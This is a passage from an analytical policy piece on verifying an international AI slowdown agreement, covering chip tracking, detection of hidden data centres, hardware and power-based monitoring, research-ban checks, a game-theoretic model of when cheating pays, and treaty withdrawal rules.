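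Chips that companies have already bought are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million more to China and the other 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Epoch has identified the sites that house only 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

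Inspectors would have to find undeclared sites from the outside, and size makes an enormous difference.

| Size of site, in H100s | Power use | Outward signs | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | Usually, though a determined state might hide it |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling plant too big for the building | Mostly, unless the owner hides it |
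| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Coolers like those on a hospital or hotel | Rarely |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container | Almost never |

The threshold of 10,000 rests on one study of satellite images, in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but they probably could not find every cluster of 16 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether data centres could be hidden underwater, but it is unclear whether such sites could work at the scale that frontier training needs.

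A hidden site with 10,000 chips may not be dangerous while the most dangerous models take 100,000 to train. But even at the slowest pace of improvement that Barnett cites, 10,000 chips could be enough to train equally dangerous models a little over two years later. That pace comes from a period when nobody restricted research, so a limit on chips would stay effective longer if governments also limited research.

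A government could also split a training run across many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the method is improving. Barnett also raises the political problem that both countries may keep AI chips in military data centres they would refuse to open. As with Saddam Hussein's palaces, outsiders could not tell whether a refusal hid a violation or an ordinary military secret.

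### Watching what the chips do

Under most proposals people could keep using existing models, so inspectors at a declared site would have to tell ordinary use from secret training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The others rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but a country could probably get around the equipment until engineers have done much more work on it.

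Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. On-site inspection and coarse monitoring of electricity are ready now. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are much further from use, including meters inside chips that count calculations, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and built-in off switches. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread.

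Current chips have some features that could help check a slowdown. Nvidia's H100 counts its own calculations and has a protected area that can be used to verify the software it runs. But Nvidia designed the counters to find bugs, and as of April the protection did not work for jobs spread across many chips, which includes all frontier training. The draft agreement also assumes that the security of today's chips would probably not withstand an attack by a determined state.

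The owner's software can't alter sensors outside the chip, so they avoid some of these problems. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test in which a probe on the power supply of one Nvidia chip recorded 23.4 hours of current under different kinds of work. A program that had learned only the pattern of permitted work caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

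That result is impressive for one chip and a small model, but at the same rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to compare readings from many chips before accusing anyone. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that it is failing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another tool at the research stage, which would record the data going in and out of a cluster from outside the chips.

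Inspections can also reveal secrets, which is one reason rivals rarely agree to limit arms. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) suggests that software could do some of the inspecting. Both sides would agree on a program, run it on one side's private data inside protected hardware, and see only the result. The British government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated a version in which each party kept its data private. Harack thinks the method is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. For the most sensitive cases, he proposes a neutral data centre that both countries oversee. Building it would take a few years of research and engineering.

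As a crude fallback, a country could already switch off its chips and let the other country's inspectors confirm that they stay off. Barnett describes this as a last resort because it would also end the income from existing models. Governments would accept it only if they were very frightened, but it makes verification at declared sites possible, though expensive, without the missing technology.

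### Checking research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research. The paper leaves open which research governments should ban, and negotiating that would itself be hard.

Much of this research is small enough to hide. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind the open models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than eight H100 chips. No known technique could find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail at larger scale, so researchers have to test them on many more chips before using them in a frontier model. Inspectors could therefore review the training code on declared clusters for unfamiliar methods. This would make it hard for a secret project to use its discoveries on those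 clusters, though it could still use them at a hidden site.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes could also help check a slowdown, because Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. Governments already have experience with both. The US securities regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff. The convention also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no country has used that right.

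These methods would probably work better in the United States, where employees of AI companies already sign public letters about AI's dangers, than against a secret Chinese state project. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which Beijing would probably see as recruiting spies. Automated review of a company's code could be less intrusive if it reported only possible violations, but inspectors would have to be sure that the company had submitted all its code. Scher warns that governments could also use such monitoring for political repression.

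A slowdown would be harder to check if AI systems took over the research. A secret project would then need fewer specialists, leaving fewer people who might reveal it, and could run on a modest number of hidden chips. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem for this reason. A ban on research would be easiest to check if governments adopted it before AI could do most of the work.

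### Why time runs out during a pause

Detecting a violation is useful only if the other country can respond before it falls behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time that country would have to respond. In the model, one country trails the other by six months, close to the measured gap between American and Chinese models.

The follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap narrows, and so slows down. In the model, the follower needs 12 months to close the six-month gap, so the leader could pause alone for up to a year and still be ahead.

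If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, but companies keep adding chips to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that secretly restarted after two years would do its own research four times as fast as when the pause began. It would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12, even though the visible gap had not changed.

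Gan then asks when monitoring is worth its cost. In the example, a pause that both countries keep is worth 2.5 to each, and a race is worth 1. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, but if it is caught in time, the race resumes and it gets 1. A country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the time to respond gets shorter, monitoring must find violations faster to keep that chance at 32 percent, and faster monitoring costs more.

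| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Below the 1.5 gained by not racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile in month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. Cooperation would last until month 25.5 if the follower also agreed to match the leader's safety research, since the pause would then be safer and worth more to both. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, and by then too little of the planned three-year pause would be left for a cheater to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause. Cooperation would end sooner, in month 10.9, if a country took two months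 to restart its programme.

### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend on Gan's illustrative numbers. The six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgment, and the weights the countries give to survival and control are not based on evidence. The example also assumes that racing is less risky than in the AI Futures Project's scenario. If a full-speed race carried that scenario's 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the agreement would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that, the leader would rather keep waiting than rejoin such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. If the chance were 25 percent, the pause would be worth so little that cooperation would fail almost at once.

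Gan also assumes that being overtaken, even temporarily, is a decisive loss. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first. If only reaching that stage first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

The model probably makes cheating look easier than it would be, because it assumes the follower can run its normal programme in secret. With inspectors at every large site, the follower would have to use hidden chips and would probably take longer. But the model leaves out false alarms and the secrets that monitoring would expose, both of which make an agreement harder.

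The basic mechanism is more convincing than the dates. As long as both countries keep adding chips, either could break out of a pause faster each year, leaving the other less time to respond. That time would stop shrinking if the stock of chips stopped growing. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include caps on chip production, which would slow the loss of response time but hurt companies that need more chips to serve customers.

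In Gan's model, a large lead could make cheating slower but also more tempting, which complicates Chris McGuire's advice to widen the American lead before negotiating. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for the agreement to start at Gan's baseline cost. An advantage in chips therefore gives an agreement more time. However, if the leader expected a race to give it 60 percent of the control instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from a pause, and cooperation would end after 2.9 months.

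### Leaving the agreement

Agreements of this kind need rules for leaving, because governments rarely give up the right to withdraw. Finke recommends a fixed period of five years. If the members could not then agree on the conditions for resuming larger training runs, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. Any country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement started to build one.

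Arms control treaties commonly let a party withdraw over "extraordinary events", a phrase that leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise it. An AI agreement could face similar disputes soon after it began, since a surprising new model might count as an extraordinary event.

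A five-year term, which Plan A also uses for its pause, is much longer than cooperation lasts in any of Gan's main examples. Gan suggests an earlier scheduled restart or detection standards that tighten over time. Shorter terms with regular reviews would fit the model better, although companies that expected the limits to end soon would spend the pause preparing to race again. Inspectors should also keep working until the four-month notice period ends. After a year's pause, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only about 2.4 months to catch up, so it could give notice, start cheating the same day and be ahead before the notice period ended.

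### How much certainty is enough?

The objection that nobody can verify an AI agreement applies much less to a limit on very large training runs than to a ban on research, or to a limit so low that inspectors must find clusters of 16 chips. Very large runs need sites that satellites can usually see, and inspectors could be there from the first day. R Street's worry that cheating would be invisible is justified if monitoring is done only from outside the building, so the proposals put inspectors, sensors or whistleblowers inside.

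The remaining disagreement is about how much certainty a government needs. Gan's 32 percent chance of detection would deter a country that weighed its gains and losses as the model assumes, but a country that cheated anyway would still escape detection 68 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require monitoring that finds violations six times as fast. By Gan's figures, this would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains by not racing. Sacks probably has this kind of assurance in mind, and nobody can provide it at an acceptable cost today. A government that only wants to make cheating not worth the risk needs much less certainty.

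Barnett notes that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust. The inspectors were counting missiles, which are easier to count than hidden chips, but the example still weakens the claim that rivals never accept inspections from each other.

### Would an incident channel lead to limits?

An incident channel would give the two governments named contacts, some shared definitions and practice in exchanging technical facts, all of which a treaty would need. The ozone agreements are an encouraging example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries mainly to research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two years later. Finke uses the convention as a model for AI but would set limits in the first stage, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

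The 1998 military maritime agreement resembles the incident channel more closely, but it is less encouraging because its meetings have not led to limits on either navy. From a notification, a government learns about one failure, but not how many chips the other country has or how it uses them. The September texts provide no way to find out.

Tying incident notification too closely to limits could damage the notification channel. Finke considers making a period without AI incidents a condition for relaxing limits, but warns that it would be weak evidence of safety and that someone could stage an incident to keep the limits in place. A government that wanted the limits lifted would also have a reason to stop reporting its own accidents. The incident record should therefore not decide whether limits continue.

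In the AI dialogue, the two governments could prepare for limits more directly by exchanging lists of large data centres, as Barnett suggests. Satellites can already see most sites above 10 megawatts, so listing those would reveal little. Each government could practise verification on a small scale by comparing the other's list with its own images and asking about any missing sites. Beijing might hesitate to list sites that hold smuggled American chips unless Washington promised not to use the list to enforce its export controls.

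The equipment would take longest. If chip companies began developing on-chip controls in January 2027, Ansari's figures imply that the controls would not be widespread until between mid-2032 and 2035. The governments could open a phone line within months, but waiting for it to build trust before starting on the equipment would push those dates back. They could pay for the research now without promising to use the results, and test early versions together on a small cluster in a neutral country.
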